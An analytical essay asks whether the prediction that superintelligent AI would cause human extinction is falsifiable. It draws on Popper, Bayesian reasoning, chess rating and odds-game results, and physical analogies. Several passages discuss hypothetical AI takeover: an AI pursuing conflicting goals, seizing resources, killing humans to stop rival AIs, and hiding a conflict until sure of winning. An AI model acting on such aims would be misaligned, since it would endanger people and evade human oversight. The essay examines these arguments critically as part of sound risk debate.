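# Why extinction-level AI risk is hard to falsify: predicting the outcome without predicting the method

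## What does it mean to call the prediction of AI extinction unfalsifiable?

A superintelligence is an AI that is better than every human at almost every mental task. Nobody has built one yet, though companies and governments are trying, and a small group of researchers has argued for decades that success would mean human extinction. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Nate Soares, its president. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that if any company or group, anywhere, builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and current understanding, every person on Earth will die. They say this claim, which we will call the extinction claim, is not an exaggeration, and they think people can still prevent the outcome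 by not building a superintelligence. They also argue that we can predict that a superintelligence would defeat humanity without being able to predict how.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the standard objection to the prediction of AI extinction in a June 2023 essay for his firm, a16z. He called the position "non-scientific" and asked what its testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that the world was getting into a danger zone. The only answer he reported hearing was "You can't prove it won't happen!" Andreessen was attacking the argument that governments should drastically restrict AI because nobody can rule out the catastrophe. If no evidence could count for or against the prediction, the same argument would justify drastic precautions against anything a person can imagine.

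The charge that the prediction of AI extinction is unfalsifiable matters, but it is less clear than it sounds, because "unfalsifiable" has a technical meaning in the philosophy of science and several looser ones in argument.

### Popper's criterion, and a case against it

The technical meaning comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *Science*, Popper (1957) recalled wondering in Vienna in 1919 what separated Einstein's theory of gravitation from the psychological theories of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. He was struck by the risk Einstein took of being proved wrong, not by the theory's truth, since few people in his circle believed it yet. If Einstein was right, the sun's gravity bends passing starlight, and stars that lie close to the sun in the sky should look slightly displaced away from it. Daylight normally hides these stars, but astronomers can photograph them during an eclipse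 and compare their positions with photographs taken at night. Finding no shift would have refuted the theory, but Arthur Eddington's expedition made the comparison in 1919 and found the shift.

Popper found no comparable risk in the theories of Freud or Adler. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. A Freudian could explain the murderer by repression and the rescuer by sublimation. An Adlerian could explain both by feelings of inferiority, since one man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper concluded that no human behaviour could contradict either theory, so the confirmations their admirers reported did not support them. He held that a good scientific theory forbids certain things to happen, and that a theory no conceivable event could refute is not scientific.

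Falsifiability is a weaker requirement than most people who invoke it suppose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008) explains that Popper, in his last statement on the matter, held that falsifiability concerns only the logical structure of sentences. A sentence is falsifiable if it contradicts the description of some event that is logically possible to observe. On this reading, whether anyone can make the observation in practice doesn't affect whether the sentence counts as science.

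Some philosophers think the criterion was a mistake altogether. Norton (2025), in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, argues that bad theories pass Popper's test easily. Nineteenth-century flat-earth maps put the North Pole at the centre of a disc, which makes the distance from the tip of Africa to the tip of South America far greater than on a globe. Any ship's navigator could check that distance, so the theory was falsifiable. It was still crank science, because its proponents put it forward despite existing evidence against it. Some respectable ideas also fail the test. For most of the history of atomism, its supporters had to say that atoms were far too small to detect. Cosmologists assume that the universe is roughly uniform at a large enough scale, and if space is infinite, they can always answer an irregularity by pointing to a larger scale.

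Norton judges a claim by how much the evidence supports it, which is a matter of degree. He still treats apparent unfalsifiability as a symptom of one of two problems. Either the claim is so remote from experience that no evidence can bear on it, or evidence has already counted against it and its defenders keep explaining that evidence away.

I find it useful to hold on to both halves of this when the subject is AI.

 

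Showing that the extinction claim is falsifiable would do very little to support it, since the claim that the Earth is flat is also falsifiable. If the extinction claim is unfalsifiable, it could still be true and reasonable to believe, so the evidence for it has to be examined in either case.

### Evidence by degrees

Yudkowsky and Soares have their own way of asking, which is Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how a new observation should change a belief. Soares (2016), in *Bayes' rule*, gives it in terms of odds:

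posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival before the observation, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, gives a medical example in which one patient is sick for every four who are healthy. A test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1:4 by 3 gives posterior odds of 3:4, or about a 43% probability that a patient who tests positive is sick. The patient is probably still healthy, but the doctor has good reason to worry more than before.

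In Bayesian terms, Popper's refutation is the extreme case. If an observation is impossible under a hypothesis but happens anyway, the likelihood ratio is zero and so are the posterior odds. An observation with a ratio of 1 is equally probable whether or not the hypothesis is true, so it should not change anyone's mind. Most evidence has a ratio between 0 and 1, or above 1.

*Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007) gives a notorious example of a typical mistake about the likelihood ratio. In February 1942, the California official Earl Warren testified about Japanese-Americans, whom he suspected of forming a "Fifth Column", a hidden group working for the enemy. When a questioner pointed out that there had been no sabotage so far, Warren replied that this was the most ominous sign of all. But a period without sabotage is more probable if there are no saboteurs than if there are,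 even allowing that real saboteurs might bide their time. The likelihood ratio was therefore below 1, and the lack of sabotage should have made Warren at least a little less suspicious.

The medical example illustrates conservation of expected evidence, the rule that if one result would raise your confidence in a claim, the opposite result must lower it. A negative test has a likelihood ratio of one seventh (10% of the sick, 70% of the healthy), which lowers the probability of sickness from 20% to about 3%. Positive results occur 42% of the time and negative results 58% of the time. The average of the two posterior probabilities, weighted by those frequencies, is exactly the 20% the doctor started with, so no test can be guaranteed in advance to move a belief in a chosen direction.

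The changes need not be equal in size, since a rare result can change a belief a lot while the common result changes it only slightly in the other direction. This leaves room for a good deal of honest disagreement about AI. But anyone who counts a hostile act by a present-day AI as support for the extinction claim has to count the absence of such acts as some evidence against it.

### The logical form of the claim

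"If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is a universal conditional. It means that if any system is a superintelligence built with methods like today's, every human dies. In principle, one such superintelligence existing alongside living humans would refute the claim, so it meets Popper's logical criterion for falsifiability. It is also bold by his standards, because it rules out every future in which the two coexist. The claim is stronger than the worry behind it, since an AI that killed all but a few thousand people would refute it as written but would still be a catastrophe.

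The prediction contains no date, however. If a superintelligence had been running for ten years and everyone was well, a defender could still say that the deaths were on their way, and no finite wait would prove otherwise. Without a deadline, the prediction rules out nothing that people could observe. Its terms also need fixed definitions, because a defender faced with survivors could decide that the machine was not really a superintelligence, or that its makers' methods were not even remotely like those of 2025. Popper called saving a theory by reinterpreting it after the fact a "conventionalist stratagem", and he thought that this was always possible and always damaged the theory's standing. The remedy is to write down beforehand what would count as a superintelligence and how long to wait.

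Norton, drawing on the logician Carl Hempel, notes that a sentence can be falsifiable while its negation is not. A single exception would refute "All electrons have spin one half", but nothing could refute "There exists an electron that does not have spin one half", because nobody can check every electron. Similarly, the negation of the extinction claim is that at least one superintelligence, made by methods like today's, would leave survivors. However many such machines ended in disaster, the next might be the exception. By the strict criterion, then, the sceptic's view is the unfalsifiable one. I doubt this should embarrass any sceptic, and it mostly illustrates Norton's complaint that the criterion gives bad results.

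The more serious difficulty is that no human would be left to see the prediction come true. If the claim were "anyone who drinks from this bottle dies", one person could drink and the others would learn something from either result. The extinction claim covers everyone, so if someone builds a superintelligence, humans can record the result only if the claim is false. If nobody builds one, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares are asking for, the direct test never takes place.

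Living people can therefore see the claim refuted but never confirmed. Humanity's survival of every prediction of doom so far is little or no evidence against the claim, though people often argue that it is. As long as no superintelligence exists, we would expect humanity to survive whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1, or very near it. Survival alongside a superintelligence would be evidence against the claim, and would refute it once the deadline had passed.

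Andreessen's own forecast that AI will not destroy the world has the opposite problem. Only the destruction of the world by AI would prove it wrong outright, and nobody would be left to point out the error.

### Three complaints under one word

Someone who calls the prediction of AI extinction unfalsifiable may mean that no observation could ever refute it. Taken literally, that is wrong, at least once the prediction has a deadline and fixed terms. The complaint has some appeal because defenders describe many separate routes to disaster, so a critic who rules out one still has to address the others. Ruling out a route still lowers the probability of extinction, and lowers it more if the prediction relied heavily on that route.

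A better complaint is that no observation could refute the claim *in time*. The decisive experiment is to build a superintelligence and see whether humanity survives, but the result would come too late to help anyone decide whether to build one. The claim is therefore logically falsifiable but not practically so. Andreessen's question about the danger zone raises this complaint, since he is asking for a sign that would appear before extinction.

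Whether evidence for or against the prediction can be found in advance depends on the reasons behind it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that sufficiently smart AIs will develop goals of their own that conflict with human ones. If that follows from something general about how developers train AI, it should have consequences for weaker systems that people can study safely, and whether those consequences appear would be evidence about the claim. If it applies only above some threshold of ability, studying present systems may reveal very little.

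*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) suggests that optimists and pessimists about existential risk from AI disagree mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and seldom about current facts. The study used a set of language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises, and collected 209 conclusions on existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. For example, Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agree on the present state of the technology and that extinction would be unacceptable, but disagree about matters such as how fast AI abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Guests on one podcast do not represent the whole field, and the method captures what speakers say, which may differ from why they believe it. If the pattern holds more widely, gathering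 more facts about today's AI will help settle the dispute only where the two sides' causal theories imply different things about today's AI.

The remaining complaint is that the defenders avoid committing themselves. Popper distinguished two ways of doing this. Astrologers predict so vaguely that they can hardly fail, which he called a soothsayer's trick. Marx made some definite predictions, and when these failed, his followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence. Neither habit shows that the claim itself is false or untestable. People can be evasive about a testable claim, and they can stop by saying in advance what they expect to see.

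The more careful critics focus on the complaints about timing and conduct. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) grant that it would be unreasonable to demand an actual unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. But they object that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable", and they accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining data afterwards without ever making clear predictions beforehand. Andreessen's demand for any falsifying observation at all is broader, and sounds like a claim that none could exist. Logically, one could, because the prediction would be false if a superintelligence existed and people were still alive. His remark that the questions go "mainly unanswered" is a charge about conduct, which can be settled only by checking what the defenders have said.

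Critics often add that the evidence so far goes against the extinction claim. That may be right, but it is hard to reconcile with calling the claim unfalsifiable. Popper's own examples of theories that escape testing included astrology and psychoanalysis, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main problem with both turned out to be that they had failed when researchers tested them.

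## How can anyone predict that a superintelligence would win without predicting how?

An ordinary chess player facing Stockfish 17, one of the strongest chess programs, can be sure of losing without knowing how. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an entry on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses this example to explain why an outcome can be predictable when the method isn't. Predicting Stockfish's moves would require being at least as good at chess as Stockfish, but anyone who knows it is much the better player can predict that it will win. The entry applies the same reasoning to AIs that act outside games. As an AI gets smarter, its particular actions become harder to predict, but people can be more confident that it will get whatever it is aiming for.

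The novelist Vernor Vinge complained that he could not write a character much smarter than himself, because he would have had to come up with the character's ideas. He took this to mean that the future beyond superhuman intelligence was largely unpredictable. In a series of blog posts in 2008, Yudkowsky added that we can be fairly sure what a more capable agent will achieve even when we are unsure what it will do. This combination is now called Vingean uncertainty.

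After a 2023 TED talk, the host asked Yudkowsky to sketch how an AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky mentioned the chess program, then imagined sending the design of an air conditioner back to the 11th century. Even if the plans were detailed enough to build from, the builders would be surprised when cold air came out, because the machine relies on a relation between temperature and pressure that they didn't know about. Unlike a player who loses to Stockfish despite knowing all the rules, they are missing a law of nature. A superintelligence might therefore win by a method that no human has thought to rule out. The air conditioner argument is harder to check than the one from Stockfish's results, which anybody can look up, because nobody can list the laws that people have yet to discover.

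### Unknown moves, known result

It is logically consistent to predict that a superintelligence would win while calling its behaviour unknowable, though critics sometimes object that this is a contradiction. In the 2008 post "Belief in Intelligence", Yudkowsky considered a chess match between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and a lesser grandmaster he called Mr. G. Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, so in any given position he would have guessed the same move for either of them. But because he believed Kasparov was the better player, he could still predict that Kasparov would win, and a win for Mr. G would have counted against that belief.

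A chess game can go in an astronomical number of ways, and a spectator may give each one a tiny probability. The probability that Kasparov wins is the sum of the probabilities of all the games he wins, and there are so many of these that the sum can be close to 1.

The spectator's guesses about single moves do not determine the forecast of the result. Suppose that before each of Kasparov's moves, Yudkowsky writes down a probability for every legal move, and that over many moves these probabilities are well calibrated. Now replace Kasparov with a machine that picks each move at random from Yudkowsky's list, using those probabilities. Yudkowsky is exactly as uncertain about each move the machine makes as he was about Kasparov's. But he should expect Kasparov to beat a grandmaster and the machine to lose, because Kasparov's moves fit together for reasons that Yudkowsky can't see.

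If Anyone Builds It explains in a footnote where those reasons come from. The rules of chess determine which positions are winning, but no person or program can work out all the consequences of the rules. A stronger player knows more of them. When such a player makes a surprising move, the weaker player learns that their own position is probably worse than it looked, whereas the same move from a beginner would be a reason for hope.

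So someone can consistently be confident that a superintelligence would win without knowing how, but that doesn't show the confidence is justified. People are confident that Stockfish would beat a human because chess programs have beaten humans in an enormous number of games with fixed rules and clear results, whereas no superintelligence has a comparable record.

### What a rating gap implies

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, which convert a difference in rating into an expected score, where a win is worth one point and a draw half a point:

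expected score of the weaker player = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

Under the Elo rating system, two equally rated chess players each expect to score half a point per game. Each additional 400 rating points between them multiplies the odds against the weaker player by ten, so a player rated 400 points lower expects 1/11 of a point per game. A decent club player is rated roughly 1,800 points below a top engine, which puts the odds against the club player at about 31,600 to one (10^4.5). The club player can therefore predict scoring about one point in every 31,600 games without being able to predict the engine's next move.

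For very large rating gaps, these figures are extrapolations. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, an amateur rated about 1100, does the same calculation for a game against Stockfish 14, rated 3549, and gets a one in 1.3 million chance of winning. titotal warns that such estimates are crude when the ratings are very far apart, and thinks the real chance is about that of stumbling on a bug in the program.

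The rating gap between two players can also be inaccurate. ChessBase's *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (2026) describes how Pakornnarong Liukasemsarn, a young Thai player, beat Andrey Esipenko, an elite grandmaster. If Esipenko's rating was around 2700, the formula gives his opponent an expected score of less than a hundredth of a point per game. Such upsets will happen occasionally over enough games, so this one does not refute the formula. But a young player's rating often lags behind his strength, so the true gap can be smaller than the published one. In chess, people can find this out by playing more games.

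### Antipredictions

Yudkowsky (2008) has another way to justify confidence where there is no record of results. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, he uses the term "antiprediction" for a forecast that sounds startlingly specific but makes only the weak claim that the truth lies outside some small region to which people have paid too much attention.

Yudkowsky's main example is a man who, when a reporter asked about his chances in a new Australian lottery, said they were fifty-fifty, since either he would win or he wouldn't. He treated the two outcomes as equally likely, although only one combination of balls would make him win and millions would make him lose. "You won't win" is an antiprediction, and it needs no special knowledge of the lottery. Yudkowsky makes the same point about aliens. The forecast that real aliens would not look human rules out only a tiny part of the range of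 possible bodies, though it sounds bold because television aliens tend to have two arms, two legs and five fingers. He also antipredicts that aliens would have no sense of humour.

With AI, people would be overrating the chance that a superintelligence happens to want something that leaves humans alive. If that chance is as small as the chance of winning a lottery, then extinction is the more cautious prediction, and predicting survival requires special evidence.

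The argument depends on how we measure the size of the region. People have good reasons to think that a fair lottery machine gives every combination the same chance, but nobody has comparable reasons to treat all possible minds as equally likely. One commenter on the 2008 post replied that humour might be common among minds because it is useful, just as rhyme helps people remember poems. Another pointed out that defining a space of attributes does not show which combinations could exist.

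Yudkowsky's own example of timescales shows how much an antiprediction depends on the choice of scale. He argues that an AI's explosive self-improvement would probably take less than a week or more than a century. On a logarithmic scale running from the shortest meaningful time in physics to the age of the universe, the stretch between a week and a century is narrow. On a linear scale, nearly all of that range lies beyond a century, so "less than a week" becomes extremely unlikely. He fairly calls this "a pretty naive version" of the argument. An antiprediction is only as good as the reason for choosing its scale, and AI developers select goals by training, however badly, rather than at random.

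### From the chessboard to the world

To get from Stockfish to the extinction claim, the outcome argument needs at least four premises:

1. The AI is far more capable than humanity at whatever decides the contest.
2. The AI's aims really do conflict with human ones.
3. Humans have no advantage, such as numbers, weapons or control of the power supply, that is big enough to offset the gap in ability.
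4. When the AI gets what it wants, every human dies.

In an ordinary game of chess, the equivalent premises need no argument. Ratings measure the gap in skill, only one side can win, both sides start with the same pieces, and the rules define checkmate. With a superintelligence, someone has to argue for each premise, and the conclusion depends on all of them.

Matthew Barnett, one of the critics who called the theory "functionally unfalsifiable", rejects the Stockfish comparison on these grounds. He asks why creating an advanced AI should mean playing a zero-sum game against it, in which any gain for one side is a loss for the other, and why all humans should count as one player and all AIs as the other. He suggests that the AI may not want to win, or may not even be capable of wanting anything. He also asks what "winning" means, since an AI that ended up with more resources than humans would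 have won in one sense without killing anyone. A large company can defeat its competitors while their owners go on living comfortably.

When the TED host asked why an AI would turn against people at all, Yudkowsky said that almost anything it might end up wanting would lead there. If any of its wants can never be fully satisfied, it will always have a use for more material and energy. It could then kill everyone as a side effect, or to stop people from building a rival superintelligence. If this argument is right, it supplies the second and fourth premises. But it is an argument about what AIs will want, and the chess comparison only supports the step from a large gap in ability and a real conflict to a victory for the AI.

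Barnett's question about the two sides also affects that step, because if there are several powerful AIs with different aims, some of them might help people. titotal similarly suggests that humans working with a weaker but more controllable AI might defeat a much smarter rogue AI. Someone defending the prediction would have to show either that the AIs would side with each other or that help from the weaker ones would not be enough.

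### Where extra skill stops helping

A big gap in ability matters only in contests where more ability improves the chance of winning. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) distinguishes tasks so easy that humans already do them almost perfectly from tasks so hard that even a superintelligence would do them badly. In tic-tac-toe, which is one of the easy tasks, a superintelligence could not beat a careful child because two competent players always draw.

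For the hard ones, Heninger and Johnson turn to chaos theory. In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the starting point grows exponentially:

error at time t = initial error × e^(λt)

Here λ is the rate of growth, which depends on the system. Setting the error equal to the largest one that a forecaster can tolerate gives the time for which forecasts are useful:

useful time = (1/λ) × ln(tolerable error / initial error)

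The length of a forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so even much better measurements extend it only slightly. If errors grow tenfold every two days, an instrument that is a thousand times as precise adds only six days. Heninger and Johnson report that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. No amount of intelligence can eliminate the initial error, because quantum mechanics limits the precision of any measurement.

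They think the human brain may be partly chaotic too. Single neurons can behave chaotically, but how far this affects behaviour is an open question. If the effect is large, even a superintelligence could not predict how a person would respond in some situations, which would make people harder to manipulate.

Commenters on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI risk write, objected that the essay confuses predicting with steering. People cannot predict next month's weather but can prepare for whatever comes. A good pinball player doesn't need to forecast a long series of bounces, because they keep the ball where the flippers can control it. One commenter argued that chaotic systems are unusually easy to steer, because a tiny push at the right moment has large effects later. Another answered that steering such a system takes constant attention, because the AI's influence fades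 once it loses contact. A weakly superintelligent AI might, for example, lose influence over someone who went on a countryside retreat.

Each side of that exchange seems right about a different kind of plan. Chaos counts heavily against a long, intricate scheme that an AI starts and then leaves alone, but much less against one that the AI can keep watching and correcting. Chaos also doesn't rule out predicting the outcome. Forecasters who cannot say whether it will rain on a given day in July can still say that July will be warmer than January. But they can do so because they know what drives the seasons and have seen many Julys.

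### Playing without a queen

Of the premises, chess players have come closest to testing the third, that no human advantage could offset the gap. When players of very different strength want an even game, the stronger one gives "odds" by starting without some of the usual pieces. These games let us ask how much material a given amount of skill is worth.

titotal tried it against Stockfish at full strength. With the engine's queen off the board, titotal won nine games out of ten, mostly by avoiding large blunders and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. By the usual point values, the amateur began with 39 points of material against 30, an advantage of 30%. After both sides had traded off their bishops and knights, it would be 27 against 18, an advantage of 50%, and the engine would have far fewer pieces to set traps with. When Stockfish gave up two bishops instead, the first four games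 were split evenly. When it gave up a rook, titotal needed about fifty games to win one.

titotal's conclusion was that anyone who finds it obvious that a superintelligence would beat humanity from any starting position could have found it equally obvious that Stockfish would beat an amateur without its queen. That is a good reply to people who treat intelligence as unbeatable, and titotal was careful about its limits. The real world has secrets, betrayals and new technology, which favour the cleverer side. On the other hand, an AI that people caught early might face all the world's armies while still depending on humans for electricity. One reader objected that a clever AI would not let anyone discover the conflict until it was sure of winning.

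*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* goes further, claiming that a grandmaster "should reliably crush" AlphaZero, the chess program DeepMind unveiled in 2017, if AlphaZero played without its queen. The essay puts AlphaZero at about 3500 Elo and values a pawn at about 200 points, so losing the queen would reduce AlphaZero to about 1500, against the grandmaster's 2500. It concludes that superintelligence is not omnipotence. However, the claim is based on ratings, and the essay reports no games at queen odds.

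Since then, volunteers have built engines for this kind of game. A standard engine looks for the move that does best against the best possible replies, which is little help when it is a queen down, because every move loses against those replies. titotal had noticed this problem and suggested that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish at rook odds by setting traps that an amateur would fall into. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler likewise says that creating and maintaining tension matters much more in odds chess than playing the best moves.

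The volunteers worked with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's design. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the engines on his home computers, explains in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the specialised versions learned from hundreds of thousands of games, typically between a Leela network and networks that imitate human play.

A change to the search helped too. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) describes a method that keeps the engine's search from assuming too strong an opponent. The engine explores the opponent's possible replies as usual up to a set number of visits. After that, it samples replies in the proportions reached by that point, even if deeper search shows that some of them are mistakes. The search therefore continues to assume that the opponent will sometimes make mistakes.

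Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds against a fixed opponent. With the ordinary search, raising the number of positions examined per move from 800 to 20,000 reduced the engine's win rate from 35% to 25%. With the new search, the same increase raised it from 58% to 82%. More calculation made the ordinary engine worse because its search was not designed to find the moves most likely to beat a fallible opponent.

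Leela's results against people were surprising, at least in fast games. The Spectator's *Man and machine* reported that in 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then the world number two, lost a blitz match 14–2 to the version of Leela that plays without a knight. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) adds that Nakamura drew a match in bullet chess, which is even faster than blitz, when Leela played without its queen, and lost a blitz match 9.5–4.5 when it played without a rook. He had expected the missing rook to make more of a difference.

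Slower games help the humans. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a tournament where strong players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed. In 31 games that it started without a rook, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166, which gives it a performance rating of about 2321. In blitz games at the same odds against some of the world's top fifty players, it had performed at about 2909, so the humans' extra time lowered Leela's performance rating by roughly 600 points.

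The best blitz players can beat the chess engine Leela if its handicap is large enough. In March 2026, the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win a long blitz match in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, an elite blitz player, won by 20 to 14 (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*, 2026). Kaufman's *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* reports that the international master Levy Rozman had beaten an earlier version by 3 to 2 at full queen odds, playing at a slightly slower pace. Kaufman, at 78, generally loses to the queenless engine in blitz and generally beats it when he has more time. His *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) says that players usually have to make a fairly obvious blunder to lose to it at full queen odds.

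The old estimate about AlphaZero was therefore half right. It put an engine playing without its queen at about 1500, but the Leela Chess Zero project reports that a person now needs to be close to international master strength, or about 2400, just to break even at queen odds in blitz. That makes the estimate about 900 points too low for fast games. If slower play lowers the engine's performance by 600 points at queen odds, as it did at rook odds, the engine would perform at about 1800, and a grandmaster should still win almost every long game. The estimate may also have been right about AlphaZero itself, which wasn't trained to play without a queen.

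The Leela results weaken one objection to the outcome argument, that people can safely judge a large material advantage to be decisive. An engine that was already superhuman became far better at overcoming handicaps, under the same rules, once its makers trained it to exploit human weaknesses. A superintelligence that thinks much faster than people might also keep them permanently short of time, as in a blitz game. But another objection still stands, because humans still win when the engine's handicap is large enough, and chess doesn't show how many armies or power stations would match an advantage in queens and rooks.

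In the Elo formula, a human advantage worth H points reduces the effective gap in skill by H. With a gap of 1,800 points and no advantage, the weaker side's expected score is 0.00003 points a game, as before. With an advantage worth 2,000 points, it is 0.76. Someone who thought these two cases equally likely would expect the weaker side to score about 0.38, and so could not be nearly certain that the stronger side would win, even though the actual gap in skill is the same in both cases.

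## When do physical processes have predictable ends and unpredictable paths?

Anyone can predict that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, even though we can't calculate where each molecule will be ten minutes later. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example in the introduction to their 2025 book to separate "easy calls" about the future from "hard calls". Quirk's review, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes their remark that half of physics is like this, because "we know where almost all paths lead".

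The book treats human extinction by superhuman AI as an easy call too. Quirk objects that the comparison with physics suggests the certainty of a natural law, which is probably more certainty than even Yudkowsky and Soares have. They admit that easy calls can fail, and give the example of Vesna Vulović, who survived a 1972 plane crash that anyone would have expected to kill her.

How much the ice cube example supports their argument depends on why such predictions are so safe, and the reasons differ from one physical example to the next.

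### Ice, gas and atoms

Gas in a box is the simplest case. Suppose that the box holds 100 molecules that move independently, and that each is equally likely to be in either half. The chance that all of them are in the left half at a given moment is:

(1/2)^100 = 2^-100, or about 8 in 10^31

Of the 2^100 ways to divide 100 molecules between the two halves of a box, only one puts them all on the left, while about 96% put between 40 and 60 there. The division gets more even as the number of molecules, n, grows, because the share on the left typically differs from a half by about 1/(2√n). That is five percentage points for 100 molecules, but only about five trillionths for the 10^22 or so in a small box of air. We can therefore predict the gas's density and pressure without knowing which arrangement it is in, because nearly all arrangements give the same values.

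The ice melts for a similar reason. The molecules can share out the heat in vastly more ways when it spreads through the whole glass than when the ice stays cold and the water stays hot. Whether all the ice melts depends on the amounts of ice and water. If the glass loses no heat, a 20-gram cube in 200 grams of water at 80°C melts completely and leaves the water at about 65°C. With 100 grams of ice and only 50 grams of that water, the mixture settles at 0°C with about half the ice left. To predict whether the ice will all melt, we need to know that there is enough hot water, but not where each molecule is.

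We can predict radioactive decay without counting arrangements. An atom with a half-life of one minute has an even chance of decaying in the next minute, however long it has already lasted, so the probability that it survives for t minutes is 2^-t. Nobody can predict when it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 2^-60, about one in 10^18. This prediction depends on the atom never becoming more stable. If its chance of decaying began at 10% a minute and halved every minute, it would have about an 81% chance of never decaying.

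Chemists can often calculate the final mixture that a reaction will produce, even when the intermediate substances are too short-lived to observe. But this calculation doesn't show how long the reaction will take. Hydrogen and oxygen would form water at equilibrium, but a mixture of the two can sit at room temperature for years until a spark ignites it. Diamond is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressures, but at room temperature it turns into graphite too slowly for anyone to notice.

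The hydrogen mixture is probably the best physical comparison for someone who expects AI to become dangerous with little warning. We know its chemical end state in advance, and nothing visible happens until it explodes. But chemists know what the spark will do because they have ignited many such mixtures and observed the results.

Climate forecasts, like the forecast that July will be warmer than January, predict averages. Errors for single days largely cancel, and the average depends mainly on how much heat the Earth takes in and gives off. It also depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit, so a forecast for 2100 requires assumptions about human decisions.

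In all these cases, once the amounts and other general conditions are right, nearly every path leads to the same end, and small differences at the start hardly affect it. People have also tested the relevant laws on many earlier cases. An asteroid heading for Earth is different, because a slight change in its speed years earlier would have made it miss, so astronomers can predict the impact only by calculating the path.

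### The argument over endpoints

These comparisons came up in an online argument in May 2024, after MIRI (2024) set out a communications strategy to go with its shift from technical research towards policy. Matthew Barnett, who also disputed the Stockfish comparison, criticized Yudkowsky's view that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points, because he thought it reversed the usual pattern in forecasting without a good reason.

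Someone answered that people can predict the climate in 2100 but not the weather two months from now. Barnett replied that this compares an average with a single day. For the analogy to match Yudkowsky's claim, the climate in 2040 would have to be less predictable than the climate in 2100.

Some scientists project that a system of Atlantic currents, the AMOC, will collapse before 2095, with 2050 as the median date. One commenter pointed out that, if they are right, there is about a 60% chance that the currents will still be flowing in 2040, but less than a 5% chance that they will be in 2100. The commenter admitted to treating the projection's range a little loosely, but the reasoning is sound and applies to any event that can happen only once and cannot be undone. If such an event really is going to happen, it is hardest to predict whether it will have happened by a date near the median,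 and easier for later dates.

Barnett accepted that endpoints are sometimes easier to predict. In chemistry, he said, there are strong empirical and theoretical reasons to expect an equilibrium. He had seen no compelling argument that the world would settle into one particular state after advanced AI arrived, largely regardless of how people developed it. Even if it did, we would still need evidence that everyone would be dead in that state.

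A different commenter argued, more usefully I think, that knowing how a process ends usually lets people predict something about the middle. Climate scientists who make forecasts for 2100 also make them for 2040 and 2070. Astronomers who expect an asteroid to hit can say where telescopes will see it beforehand, though perhaps not its colour. People who predicted early in 2020 that Covid would infect millions within five months also had figures for the second month, even if they couldn't say how hard it would be to make a vaccine. The same holds for scale, since anyone who can explain why a nuclear war would kill billions can explain how a single bomb kills many people.

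The decay example fits this pattern, although it came from a defender of the outcome argument. The formula that gives an atom a tiny chance of surviving an hour also predicts that, of a million such atoms, about 500,000 will remain after one minute and 125,000 after three. Anyone who doubts the one-hour prediction can test the formula within a few minutes. A theory of AI doesn't have to predict every product launch, but it would be unusual if it implied nothing about the period before the end.

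Some defenders instead cited human flight. Leonardo da Vinci saw that birds could fly and guessed that people would too, long before anyone had a working aircraft. He was right, even though early designs had flapping wings and successful aeroplanes did not. One defender argued that superintelligence is similar, because human brains show that intelligence is physically possible and it would be odd if they had reached its limit.

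From watching birds, Leonardo could have predicted that human flight was possible and that people would eventually achieve it, without knowing how, but he could not have worked out whether air travel would be safe. Barnett made a similar reply. He did not dispute that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but objected to the claim that doom is more than 80% likely this century unless the world pauses AI development.

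### Counting goals like molecules

A gas can be expected to spread out evenly because nearly all its possible arrangements are evenly spread. To support the extinction claim in the same way, its defenders would need to show that nearly all the goals a superintelligence might end up with are fatal to humans. Many people have tried to show this with counting arguments, which infer that an outcome is likely because most of the possible cases lead to it.

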